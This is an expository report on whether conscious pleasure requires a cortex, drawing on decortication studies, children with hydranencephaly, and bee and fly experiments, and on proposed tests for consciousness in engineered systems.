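According to Merker, a casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with a rat without a cerebral cortex in its cage. The monkeys are the most similar to people, but they provide the weakest evidence because there were few of them and most died before they could recover.

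One natural way to look for joy in animals is to study their play. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex of newborn rats and later watched them wrestle. When neither rat in a pair had a cortex, they pinned each other on their backs about half as often as normal pairs, and for less time. Their play otherwise looked essentially normal, and was just as vigorous when measured with a movement-sensing platform.

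Damage to much smaller areas below the cortex can disrupt play more. *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, a study of 54 young rats by Siviy and Panksepp, found that damage to one small part of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73 per cent, and damage to another part reduced it by 33 per cent. The urge to play therefore seems to depend mainly on deeper structures. But an urge is closer to "wanting" than to "liking", and none of these measurements shows whether the rats had fun.

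Coppola mentions in passing that animals that lose their cortex in adulthood still show fear, anger and curiosity, and some seek out human company, but that most researchers report that signs of joy disappear. This might mean that joy depends on the cortex in a way that fear and anger don't, at least in an animal that grew up with one. Or joy might disappear because removing the cortex also kills cells in the structures below it. Either way, these animals provide better evidence that some feelings survive without a cortex than that pleasure does, and an artificial copy of what remains of their brains might be able to feel fear but not pleasure.

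### Children with hydranencephaly

In hydranencephaly, an injury before birth, often a stroke, destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres. The body reabsorbs the dead tissue, and fluid fills the space it leaves. The skull has a normal shape. The brainstem, the cerebellum and some patches of cortex usually survive. The patches are most often at the back and underside of the brain and along the midline, sometimes as far forward as the frontal lobes. They may no longer work, because they have lost their connections to the thalamus or consist largely of scar tissue.

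Doctors often classify these children as vegetative. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues examined four of them at home, with families who had bonded with them. All four still had small remnants of cortex, and neurologists had told each family that the child would certainly remain vegetative. According to Coppola's summary of Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999), *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, the children played with toys and told them apart, preferred some kinds of music to others, and were anxious around strangers. Shewmon and his colleagues concluded that all four were conscious. They also argued that the prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone believes to be unaware receives little of the stimulation she needs to develop.

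Merker joined an internet group for the families of such children and read more than 26,000 of its messages. In October 2004, he spent a week with five of the families. The children were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed, and a familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on their favourite toys, and they looked pleased when they did.

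### What the parents reported

To find out how common this behaviour is, Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed 108 parents and other caregivers. Of the survey's 408 questions, 106 had some bearing on whether the child was conscious. Not everyone answered every question:

| Question | Answers | "Yes" (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Does your child smile? | 95 | 89 |
| Does your child cry? | 99 | 91 |
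| Does your child feel pain? | 92 | 96 |
| Does your child recognise certain voices? | 91 | 88 |
| Does your child have a favourite activity? | 94 | 61 |
| Does your child show signs of "wanting more" during play? | 91 | 34 |
| Can you build up play so that your child gets more and more excited? | 87 | 31 |

Another question asked about the child's general mood. Of 98 caregivers, 58 chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", and two couldn't tell.

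The answers about play suggest that the laughing, excited children Merker met were not typical. The survey may also give too favourable a picture, because Aleman and Merker found their volunteers through a support group and its website. About 200 families used these forums, and parents whose child never responded to them had less reason to join. Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think their sample unrepresentative, but they also describe people with hydranencephaly in institutions who are strikingly passive. They suggest that loving care explains the difference, but families may also be more likely to keep a responsive child at home.

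Aleman and Merker argue that the parents weren't exaggerating. One question asked whether the parents had ever seen their child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt. It would have been easy to say yes, but 91 per cent said no, although nearly all believed that their child felt pain. The parents also reported that sight was more impaired than hearing, which fits the usual pattern of damage. These answers are good evidence that the parents described their children's behaviour accurately. They are much weaker evidence that the parents interpreted it correctly, since a parent who accurately reports that a child smiles may still misunderstand what the smile means.

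The most useful of the caregivers' answers describe when a child smiles. One caregiver wrote that a boy smiled at familiar voices but not at unfamiliar ones. A smile that depends on who is speaking requires more than a simple reflex, although it could still be a learned reaction that the child does not feel.

Severe motor disability makes all of this harder to interpret. Only 26 per cent of caregivers said their child reached for objects, and 27 per cent said their child could make choices. Many of the children have symptoms like those of cerebral palsy, so a child might badly want a toy but be unable to reach for it. The disability also prevents the behaviour that would help researchers most, such as working to hear one song again but not another. Even this behaviour would be clearer evidence of "wanting" than of felt pleasure.

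Merker gives particular weight to absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding. In the survey, 60 per cent of caregivers said their child had such blank spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child can only be coming back to consciousness. But doctors link these seizures to lost consciousness because of what patients who can talk say afterwards. In a child who can't talk, a seizure might interrupt responses that were unconscious all along.

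The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests a different test, which is to check whether the children's sleep alternates between phases with and without rapid eye movements, as other people's does. One mother said that she often saw such movements in her sleeping daughter. A commenter replied that a brain could go through these phases without any experience, and the test does seem to depend on rapid eye movements accompanying dreaming in these children, as they do in most people.

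### Could the surviving cortex explain it?

Aleman and Merker doubt that the remaining patches of cortex account for what the children do. The visual areas at the back of the brain often survive in part, while the auditory areas almost never do. If the children relied on this tissue, they should see better than they hear, but 93 per cent of caregivers said their child could hear, and only 31 per cent said without qualification that their child could see. Reliance on the brainstem explains this better, because its auditory pathways are intact while the optic nerve is often damaged.

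This is a strong argument about hearing, but it doesn't apply to joy. Some children keep cortex along the midline of the frontal lobes, and the pattern of sight and hearing doesn't rule out that this tissue contributes to their laughter.

The clearest evidence on whether positive experience requires a cortex comes from children who have none. In 1926, the neurologist Gamper described a girl who smiled as other human babies do. A post-mortem examination found no brain tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus itself didn't work. Coppola describes a more recent girl whose brain scans showed no cortex, according to the doctors who assessed them. She could laugh, cry, play with her mother and recognise her voice, and one clinician told him that she "definitely felt emotions".

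Gamper's case shows that a smile doesn't require a cortex, but a smile alone is weak evidence of pleasure. The second girl did far more, but the evidence for her feelings is mostly clinicians' impressions, and the evidence that she lacked a cortex comes from a scan, which is less conclusive than a post-mortem. Coppola also reports a child who could learn in a simple way and whose post-mortem found no neocortex, but that child was in a vegetative state. One well-documented case of a child with no cortex and a rich emotional life would be stronger evidence than many more questionnaires.

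### Solms and Michel

Even if the parents' descriptions of their children were perfectly accurate and the surviving cortex did nothing, one could still doubt that the children feel anything. Two researchers interviewed by Scientific American disagree on this point.

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, has also spent time with children with hydranencephaly. He thinks consciousness began with feeling, which he locates below the cortex. An animal with one need can follow a fixed rule, but an animal that must eat, sleep, mate and escape predators has to keep changing its priorities. It knows from its feelings which need matters most at the moment. Solms says the evidence that the children feel is "exactly the same evidence that your dog and your cat are not zombies". He thinks a brain without a cortex has only the most rudimentary consciousness.

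Matthias Michel, a philosopher who defends higher-order theories with Lau, replies that people do a great deal unconsciously. Patients with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see. In healthy people, the first wave of activity through the visual cortex also seems to be unconscious, and they report seeing something only after signals start to flow back. Children with hydranencephaly might likewise respond to a song without experiencing it. Michel says that even an experience as boring as seeing a dim light "would require something like the cortex". He is willing to attribute consciousness to other mammals, and also to birds, because they have a structure that functions like the cortex.

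On this view, Solms's comparison with pets fails. A dog behaves as if it were happy and has a cortex, and both are reasons to think that it feels as people do. For the children without a cortex, only their behavior supports that conclusion.

Solms thinks consciousness researchers went wrong by starting with vision. People can see things unconsciously, he says, but feelings are conscious by their nature. That is true of felt pleasure, but it doesn't settle whether a child without a cortex laughs from felt pleasure or only from unconscious "liking".

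Blindsight doesn't settle the question either. A patient with blindsight has most of her cortex and can say that she sees nothing. If her brainstem had a faint experience of its own, the parts of her brain that produce speech might have no access to it, just as a patient after a hemispherotomy couldn't report on the isolated hemisphere. Michel can fairly ask for evidence of such an experience, but the comparison assumes that if the patient says she sees nothing, no part of her brain has a visual experience. Someone who shares Merker's view would dispute that.

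Coppola sides cautiously with Merker and Solms. He points out that damage to small areas of the brainstem can cause coma. Textbooks also cite cases of coma after destruction of the cortex, but most of these involve poisoning or metabolic failure, which would harm deeper structures too. Electrical stimulation below the cortex can also cause sudden, intense emotions. Those who think feeling depends on the cortex can explain both facts by comparing the brainstem to a power supply, without which the cortex shuts down. On this view, stimulating the brainstem causes the cortex to produce the emotion.

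### Testing the deep brain with ultrasound

Focused ultrasound might help to separate these explanations. The technique sends sound waves through the skull to change activity in a small region of the brain. According to MIT News, it reaches deeper and is more precise than magnetic or electrical stimulation from outside the head. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it to find out which brain activity produces conscious perception. Michel is a co-author, although he and the lead author, Daniel Freeman, disagree about where consciousness arises.

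Michel's confidence would be shaken if stimulation below the cortex brought pain back in someone who had lost the ability to feel it through damage to the cortex. He says he "would be blown away". The result would be impressive because the patient could describe the pain, but she would describe it with the rest of her cortex, which might also have produced it. So the experiment could show that pain doesn't need the damaged area, but not that it needs no cortex at all. If the pain didn't return, the stimulation might have been too weak.

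*Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) describes an experiment that used this method on different parts of the thalamus in healthy people to see whether it changed what they perceived. The participants could report what they experienced, but a change in perception would fit either view, because both sides agree that the cortex and the structures below it normally work together. Researchers have not asked participants in these experiments about pleasure, though the method would allow it. A patient with extensive damage to the frontal cortex who reported sudden delight would be a good comparison.

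### What would be left in the generator

If even one of these children feels joy, the cortex isn't necessary for pleasure. Some versions of the leading theories, such as those that require a higher-order representation in the prefrontal cortex, would then be wrong. Their supporters could revise them by placing the mechanism in the brainstem instead. Coppola notes that the brainstem is well placed to integrate information, broadcast it or represent it a second time, and concludes that the cases don't favour any of the major theories.

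Leaving out the cortex would save the engineer a lot of tissue, but the result would still be far from a bare pleasure generator. The children have a whole working brainstem, a cerebellum, and a body that breathes, digests and gets hungry. They have also spent years with people who talk to them and hold them. A hotspot in a dish has almost none of these things. Coppola claims that the body, the environment and the structures below the cortex are together sufficient for behaviour that suggests basic experience. Nobody has found signs of joy after removing the body, or after removing all but one brainstem circuit.

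Merker's theory makes conscious pleasure especially unlikely in a generator that does nothing. He argues that needs become conscious because they help to decide what to do next, and a generator has no competing needs, no targets and no body to move. Its unchanging pleasure would go unnoticed, as normal breathing does.

An engineer could add the missing parts on a small scale. A robot vacuum cleaner already weighs its battery level against the dirt on the floor, tracks its position on a map of the room, and decides where to go. Merker can't exclude it for being small or simple, since he thinks arrangement matters regardless of size. He could require a richer simulation of the body and the world, but he would then have to say how rich. The children's cases don't show this, because their brainstems contain every part of the arrangement at once, along with much else that might be necessary.

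## Positive states in insects and other small nervous systems

A bumblebee has about a million neurons, roughly one for every 86,000 in a human brain. It has no cortex and nothing built like a vertebrate's brainstem, but it learns colours and finds its way home. If it can also feel pleasure, an engineer could build something that feels pleasure from a million neurons or fewer. Bees can't say how they feel, so researchers have looked for behaviour that would distinguish a good mood from ordinary appetite.

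### The judgement bias test

Anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worst when information is ambiguous. Animal welfare researchers turned this tendency into a test, originally for rats:

1. They train an animal to expect a reward after one cue, such as a blue card, and no reward or a punishment after another, such as a green card.
2. They give some of the animals a pleasant or unpleasant experience.
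3. They show all the animals a cue halfway between the two, such as a blue-green card.

If the animals that had a pleasant experience approach the blue-green card sooner or more often than the others, researchers call them optimistic and infer that they are in a positive state. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) argues on evolutionary grounds that recent experience is evidence about an animal's surroundings, so an animal that has just been in danger benefits from being cautious about a cue it can't interpret.

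A faster approach has at least three other explanations. The pleasant experience may have made the animal more active, or a taste of food may have increased its appetite. The animal may also have learned that good food is available today, and could use that information without being in any mood.

### An unexpected drop of sugar

In 2016, Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka used the test to look for a positive state in bumblebees. They trained 24 bees to enter a cylinder under a card of one colour, which held sugar water, and to stay out of a cylinder under a card of another colour, which held plain water. Half of the bees then drank a small drop of stronger sugar water just before the tests. These bees entered the cylinder faster than the others when the card's colour and position were midway between those of the two trained cards. They were no faster with the trained cards, and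 the differences for two other in-between cards were not significant.

In another experiment, a sponge pressed down on each of 35 bees for three seconds, much as a crab spider might seize a bee on a flower. Bees that had just drunk the drop went back to foraging sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine eliminated both effects. Drugs that block serotonin and octopamine, another signalling chemical in insects, made no significant difference in the sponge experiment.

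Solvi and her colleagues also tested some of the rival explanations. The drop warmed the bees' bodies, a sign of faster metabolism, but it didn't make them fly faster. A general expectation of food should have made them quicker to approach cards unlike any they had seen in training, but the drop didn't have that effect either.

Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa object in *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) that earlier foraging research might simply have called the effect an increase in appetite. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so the objection replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. That may be a fair answer to someone who thinks bees are automatons, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to create pleasure rather than just "wanting". Since dopamine affects "wanting" far more than "liking" in rats, the dopamine-blocker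 result gives some support to the idea that the drop made the bees "want" food more.

### Tests that require a choice

In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias* (2024), Procenko, Read and Nityananda used a test that didn't depend on speed. They trained 48 bumblebees to choose between two chambers based on the colour of a screen. For example, blue might mean strong sugar water on the left, and green weaker sugar water on the right. They then shook 16 of the bees for a minute, trapped another 16 under a sponge and left the rest alone. When the screen showed an in-between colour, the stressed bees were less likely than the undisturbed ones to choose the chamber where they had found the stronger sugar water.

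Procenko and colleagues numbered the colours from 1, which signalled the stronger sugar, to 5, which signalled the weaker. Their model gives the probability that a bee chooses the stronger-sugar chamber when it sees colour C as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ)).

B is the colour at which the bee is equally likely to choose either chamber, and σ, about 0.56, measures how noisy its decisions are. B was 3.38 for undisturbed bees, 2.68 for trapped bees and 2.55 for shaken ones. For the middle colour (C = 3), the formula gives probabilities of about 66, 36 and 31 per cent.

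Every bee made a choice in every test, so a loss of energy or appetite can't explain the result. The stressed bees also drank sugar at a normal rate and made no mistakes with the two trained colours. Trapped bees chose faster than undisturbed ones, so an experimenter who looked only at speed might have called them optimistic. This is a good reason to be cautious about the speeds measured in 2016. The choice test also has limits, since the experimenters knew which bees they had stressed and tested only negative experiences.

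A choice test also can't rule out a change in reward expectation as the explanation, because it measures expectation. Procenko and colleagues conclude that the stressed bees behaved as if the stronger sugar had become less likely. Perhaps a bad mood lowers a bee's expectations in this way, but expectations can also fall without one. For example, nobody thinks a weather program has moods, but it lowers its estimate of the chance of sunshine when the air pressure falls.

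*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (Strang and Muth, 2023) offers an explanation based on how animals generalise from what they have learned. Strang and Muth used six colours, A to F, and taught bumblebees that C was rewarded and F was not. Animals trained like this often respond strongly to a cue slightly further from the unrewarded cue than the rewarded one is, an effect called peak shift, and the control bees visited B about as often as C. Bees that had drunk an unexpected drop visited the ambiguous colour D more than the controls did, but they seemed to visit B less. When Strang and Muth changed the training so that there was no peak shift, the drop made no difference. They infer that the drop changes how a bee responds to a whole range of colours.

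They argue that a stronger appetite would have increased visits to B as well. This argument is weak because they counted only each bee's first 20 visits, so more visits to one colour meant fewer to the others. A better argument against the appetite explanation is that bees given the drop were no quicker to start visiting flowers.

### Optimism that spreads

Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025) that a bee can become optimistic after a 30-second encounter with another bee that has drunk sugar. In groups of 24, bees that had met a rewarded bee visited flowers of the middle colour as quickly as bees that had drunk the sugar themselves. Both groups were quicker than bees that had met an unrewarded companion.

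Sight seems to matter. The effect disappeared in the dark but survived when a long transparent partition separated the two bees, though not when the partition was shorter. The experimenters suggest that the bees have to see each other up close and that the long partition forced them to stay near it. Mendl proposes checking this by measuring how long the bees spent close together.

The researchers also tested the bees' choices in a T-shaped maze, where the rewarded group more often chose the arm that had held the stronger sugar. Mendl says these bees had drunk the sugar themselves, but the published data file lists only bees that had met a rewarded or unrewarded companion, so the maze probably tested contagion directly. An increase in activity alone is unlikely to explain the bees' choices.

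Mendl considers the study well designed and concludes that the observer bees were in a positive state, though he leaves open whether they felt it. However, a bee that sees a nestmate moving excitedly could infer that good food is nearby. That inference would be useful to an animal that gathers food for a colony and would produce the same choices in the maze. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether the encounter also helps a bee recover from a simulated attack, which has little to do with how much food there is.

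### Lip-licking and rolling balls

Researchers have searched more directly for "liking" in bees by adapting a method they use with rats. *Do bees have inner lives?* describes experiments in which Barron and his colleagues offered bumblebees drops from a pipette. After finishing a drop of sugar water, a bee kept extending her tongue into the air and retracting it. If the drop was slightly salty, she backed away, shook her head and wiped her tongue. But when the researchers warmed a bee until she was dehydrated, she drank the salty water and made the same tongue movements as she had after sugar. The reaction therefore depended on her needs as well as the taste.

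The team also distinguished these movements from the desire to eat. According to Smithsonian Magazine, chemicals such as dopamine made the bees more eager for sugar without increasing the tongue movements. An endocannabinoid, a substance that can amplify rewarding sensations, made them less eager but increased the movements when they did drink.

This is better evidence for "liking" than a judgement bias is, because the two can change in opposite directions in the same animal. It still doesn't show that the bee enjoys the sugar, since the reactions of decerebrate rats also change with hunger.

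Samadi Galpayage, Chittka and colleagues looked for enjoyment that didn't involve food, and reported in 2022 that bumblebees on their way to a feeder often stopped to roll small wooden balls. None of the 45 bees was rewarded for this. Some did it only once, and one did it 117 times. Other bees later preferred the colour of a chamber where they had found balls to roll, even when the balls were gone. The researchers described the rolling as play. The preference suggests that something about rolling balls was rewarding, but the bees might have been practising movements they would need on flowers, and they could have had an urge to practise without enjoying it.

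### Criteria for emotion-like states

Such experiments need a standard for deciding when a reaction is more than a reflex. David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed one in 2014, which Bee-ing Human summarises in terms of four properties:

- **Persistence:** the state outlasts whatever caused it.
- **Scalability:** a stronger cause produces a stronger response.
- **Valence:** the state is positive or negative.
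- **Generalisation:** the response extends to situations similar to the original one.

Anderson and Adolphs also expected an emotional state to influence several kinds of behaviour. The effect of the sugar drop outlasted the drop itself and changed how bees responded to both an ambiguous card and a simulated attack. The direction of both changes suggests positive valence. But Solvi and colleagues gave every rewarded bee the same amount of sugar, so their experiment did not test scalability.

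The criteria are useful for excluding a simple reflex, such as a tongue movement that stops as soon as the sugar is gone. They are much less useful for identifying feeling, and Anderson and Adolphs didn't intend them for that. An engineer could build a toy car with a capacitor that gains electric charge with each flash of blue light and then slowly loses it. While any charge remains, the car drives towards lights of all colours and recovers more quickly from collisions. The car's state persists, grows with the number of flashes, favours approach and affects its behaviour in several situations, but we have no more reason to attribute pleasure to the car than to the tiny networks.

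### Flies, larvae and worms

The evidence of lasting positive states gets weaker as nervous systems get smaller. An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, the fruit fly is the only insect apart from the honeybee and bumblebee that researchers have given a judgement bias test. In 2018, Deakin and colleagues taught flies to approach an odour paired with sugar and avoid another paired with electric shocks. They then shook some of the flies, which made them less likely to approach a mixture of the two odours. This is evidence of a negative state in flies, but nobody has yet shown that flies have the same kind of optimism as bees.

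Other experiments give some evidence of positive states in flies. In 2025, Triphan, Huetteroth and colleagues reported that some flies repeatedly visited a small spinning carousel and stayed on it, although it offered neither food nor a mate, while others avoided it. When two carousels took turns spinning, some flies moved between them to follow the motion. These visits look voluntary, but they do not show whether a ride leaves the flies in a better state. In 2012, Shohat-Ophir and colleagues found that male flies drank less alcohol after mating than after repeated rejection by females. A rewarding event therefore had a lasting effect on an unrelated choice, but this may reflect a reduced need for reward, without any lingering enjoyment.

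A newly hatched fly larva has only about 3,000 neurons in its brain, but it can learn that an odour comes with sugar. Gerber and Hendel found in 2006 that trained larvae followed the odour when there was no sugar around them, but not when they were already on food as sweet as the training reward. The larvae apparently use the odour to search for something better than what they have. This is evidence that they expect a reward, which goes beyond simple approach, but it isn't evidence of a positive state that continues after the reward.

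The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. It alternates between roaming and staying in one small area, and it is more likely to stay where food is plentiful. Serotonin prolongs these stays, which can last for minutes. The state persists and usually has a favourable cause, but a feeding routine could keep a worm near food without any pleasure. The evidence for a negative state is clearer. In 2023, Tee and colleagues reported that worms sped up after an electric shock of a few seconds and kept moving fast for more than a minute, even though they were leaving food behind. The team suggested that this might be a simple form of emotion, similar to fear. Researchers haven't found a comparable response to anything good.

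### Barron and Klein's argument

A different approach starts with the brain's structure. In 2016, Andrew Barron, who later worked on the bees' tongue movements, and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have experiences. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Merker is right that, in vertebrates, the upper brainstem's model of the body, its needs and its surroundings is sufficient for basic experience.
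2. Insect brains contain structures that do the same job, including the central complex, which tracks the insect's position and helps to select its movements.
3. So insects also have basic experience.

The jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the head and injects venom into and around its central complex. The cockroach can still walk, and it follows when the wasp pulls on its antenna, but it rarely starts walking unprompted. This suggests that the central complex does more than produce leg movements.

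Barron and Klein don't extend the conclusion to every animal with neurons. A hungry ant can return to a place where it found food, whereas a hungry roundworm mostly moves around more and reacts to what it meets. They conclude from this that the worm lacks the necessary model of itself in its surroundings. On this view, the difference between a worm and an insect is how their brains are organised, so a brain with fewer neurons than an ant's might still qualify.

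Anyone who agrees with Michel that experience requires something like a cortex will reject the first premise. A weakness of the second premise is that an insect might keep track of its position and needs with a simple calculation, without experiencing anything. The biologist Shelley Adamo has pointed out that engineers can give robots much of the behaviour that people take as evidence of feeling in insects, and evolution tends to favour solutions that use few resources in animals that have to carry their brains in flight. Barron and Klein also argue only that insects have experiences. An insect could experience its surroundings without enjoying anything, so the argument needs support from evidence about valence, such as the tongue movements.

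### A fly's brain in a computer

In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of an adult fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They based the wiring on electron microscope images of a real brain and used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

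When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Activating bitter-sensing neurons at the same time reduced this response. The model also predicted which other neurons would take part, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions.

Few people would say that the model enjoys sugar, partly because it leaves out much of what could make sugar matter to a fly. It has no hunger, doesn't learn, and mostly omits chemicals such as dopamine that spread beyond individual connections. Its neurons are silent until someone activates them. Barron's bees responded differently to salty water when dehydrated, but the model has no bodily needs that could change its response to a taste. Its feeding reaction therefore lacks the flexibility that makes lip-licking in a rat or a bee useful as a measure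 of "liking".

Programmers could add hunger, learning, dopamine and a simulated body to a model of the fly brain. If flies feel pleasure, whether a complete model would feel it too depends on whether simulating a brain can produce experience, which is also disputed for human brains. Someone who doubts that flies feel anything would have the same doubt about even a perfect model.

### Smaller than the smallest animal

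If a fly enjoys sugar, as evidence from bees and flies suggests, then its 140,000 neurons are enough for pleasure, and a simpler system could probably feel it too. About 77,500 of those neurons lie entirely within the optic lobes, which process vision. People born blind enjoy food, so an engineer copying the fly's pleasure could probably leave these neurons out, and about 62,000 would remain. Many of the remaining neurons help the fly walk, groom, court and escape, which a system built only to feel pleasure would not need to do.

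The engineer couldn't simply keep removing parts until only the pleasure was left. On Merker's theory, the circuits that compare needs and select actions are part of what makes a fly conscious, as well as helping it survive. A neuron that seems to serve only movement might also send signals back to the circuits that evaluate the sugar. Nobody has identified a group of neurons in a fly that would still produce pleasure without the rest.

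Behavioural experiments can't find the lower limit either, because they require an animal with senses, muscles and enough neurons to learn or choose. If 50 isolated neurons could feel pleasure, a judgement bias test couldn't detect it, because they couldn't approach a stimulus.

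## Whether anyone could verify that an engineered structure feels

No existing test could verify that an engineered pleasure generator works. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, say the field still has to develop a test for consciousness. They want one that covers infants, unresponsive patients, animals, lab-grown brain tissue and computers. Researchers have proposed inspecting a system's parts, talking to it, and connecting it to a human brain.

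### Checklists drawn from theories

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) lists fourteen properties, each of which at least one scientific theory treats as necessary for consciousness. They include a limited-capacity workspace, a monitor that separates reliable perceptions from noise, and the pursuit of goals. Butlin and colleagues don't choose between the theories, but they hold that a system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious. The likelihood depends on how closely the system's functions match the theory, how strong the evidence for the theory is, and how probable it is that consciousness consists in performing the right computations.

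The evidence for theories of consciousness is hard to judge because researchers have rarely run tests that could prove them wrong. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a review of experiments on these theories, in which only 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory and only 7 per cent tested more than one.

A checklist can at least be applied to a machine that neither speaks nor acts. But a bare pleasure generator would have none of the fourteen properties on Butlin and colleagues' list. Even recurrence counts only in modules that process inputs, and the generator has no inputs. Lacking all fourteen wouldn't prove that it feels nothing, since the list leaves out integrated information theory, under which a loop of two units qualifies as conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a 2025 follow-up, likewise treats indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence.

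The engineer could also read the list and add the missing parts. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model (2026)* describes a "gaming problem", which arises when designers make a system appear to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences that it may not have. Adding a part on purpose is misleading if the part merely accompanies consciousness in evolved brains, but not if consciousness consists in having that part. The small network argument suggests that an engineer could add most of the parts very easily.

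None of the fourteen properties concerns pleasure. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* lists thirteen others that concern valence, although several describe only pain, and it leaves open whether any of them is necessary or sufficient. Their requirements differ greatly. One comes from the Conscious Turing Machine, a model in which pleasure is a signal intense enough to take over short-term memory, and one large number in a single memory store might satisfy it. Another requires the system to choose its actions by how pleasant it expects future states to be, which a generator can't do.

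### How a checklist becomes a score

In September 2026, Chandaria and colleagues published a method for turning such evidence into one probability. They sort theories by the level of description that each takes to matter: a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its physical parts, the way it maintains itself as an organism, or its engagement with its surroundings. Each level has its own indicators, 37 in all. The calculation goes as follows:

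1. For each indicator, estimate how often it occurs in systems that have what theories at its level require, and how often it occurs in systems that don't.
2. Use these estimates and the evidence to work out, for each level, the probability p that the system has what those theories require. Evidence at one level also affects the others, though less strongly.
3. Multiply each p by a weight w, the probability that this level is the one that matters, and add up the results:

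probability of consciousness = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅.

Suppose an indicator occurs in 80 per cent of systems that meet a level's requirement and 20 per cent of those that don't. Finding it in a system multiplies the odds that the system meets the requirement by 80/20, or 4. If the probability was 20 per cent beforehand, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability becomes 50 per cent. If the indicator is absent, the odds fall to 1:16, and the probability drops to about 6 per cent.

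Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the method with invented evidence about several systems, including two readings of the evidence about large language models, one by an optimist and one by a sceptic:

| System | Equal weights | 40 per cent each on behaviour and computation | 40 per cent each on organism and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
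| Language model (optimist) | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model (sceptic) | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The optimist's score changes by a factor of eight across the columns, although the evidence about the language model is the same in each. The weights come from philosophical argument, so any disagreement about the theories also affects the score.

The estimates in step 1 have a similar weakness. Doctors can measure how often a blood test gives a false alarm by trying it on people they know are healthy, but nobody has a collection of machines known to be unconscious. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that estimates based on people may not carry over to very different systems, and they borrow their estimates from the Digital Consciousness Model as a rough approximation.

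For a pleasure generator, the disagreement would be extreme. Suppose the engineer builds a causal loop and arrives at probabilities of 0.01 for behaviour, 0.05 for computation, 0.9 for causal structure, 0.05 for the organism and 0.01 for its surroundings. Equal weights give a score of about 0.20. A supporter of integrated information theory who puts 80 per cent of the weight on causal structure and 5 per cent on each of the other levels gets 0.73. Someone who gives causal structure no weight and weights the other four levels equally gets 0.03.

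The engineer also has to decide how to treat the generator's lack of behaviour. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish an indicator that is absent from one that doesn't apply, and say that an inapplicable indicator should leave the probability unchanged. They discuss people with complete locked-in syndrome, who are awake but can't move even their eyes. Counting the missing behaviour against such a person would be a mistake, because paralysis explains it. A generator never had any behaviour to lose, so it is less clear that its lack of behaviour should leave the probability unchanged. Three absent indicators like the one in the example would reduce a probability of 20 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, while three inapplicable ones would leave it at 20 per cent.

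A high score would suggest that a system is conscious, but the system could still feel neutral or miserable, because only one of the six organism-level indicators concerns valenced feeling.

### Conversation as a test

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing machines by talking to them. Examiners would ask about ideas that people grasp easily because they have experiences, such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving the death of the body. They would have to keep the machine away from human writing about consciousness beforehand, so that it couldn't repeat what people say. A machine that understood these ideas anyway, or came up with them by itself, would presumably be drawing on its own experiences.

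David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied in 2021 that the test has an "audience problem". People want such a test because they suspect that a machine could behave as if it were conscious without having any experience. Anyone who suspects this can also suspect that an unconscious machine could answer well enough to pass. The result would mainly convince people who already accepted the machine's behaviour as evidence of experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel still consider the test progress, since it could be useful to theorists with different doubts.

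A pleasure generator couldn't take Schneider's test because it has no language. Schneider treats passing as evidence of consciousness but doesn't treat failing as evidence against it, so the engineer would learn nothing. Adding a language system wouldn't help, since the examiners would then be testing that system.

### Connecting a machine to a human brain

In Schneider's other proposal, the chip test, surgeons replace a part of a person's brain that supports consciousness with a chip, then ask whether anything has disappeared from the person's experience. If the person notices no loss, the chip may be made of the right material for consciousness.

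Udell and Schwitzgebel find the audience problem here too. As with the gradual replacement of neurons, a chip that sends the right signals will leave a person's reports unchanged whether or not her experience has changed. If she does report a loss, the chip may have sent the wrong signals. Even a reliable result would apply only to a chip working inside a living brain, but a generator has to feel pleasure on its own.

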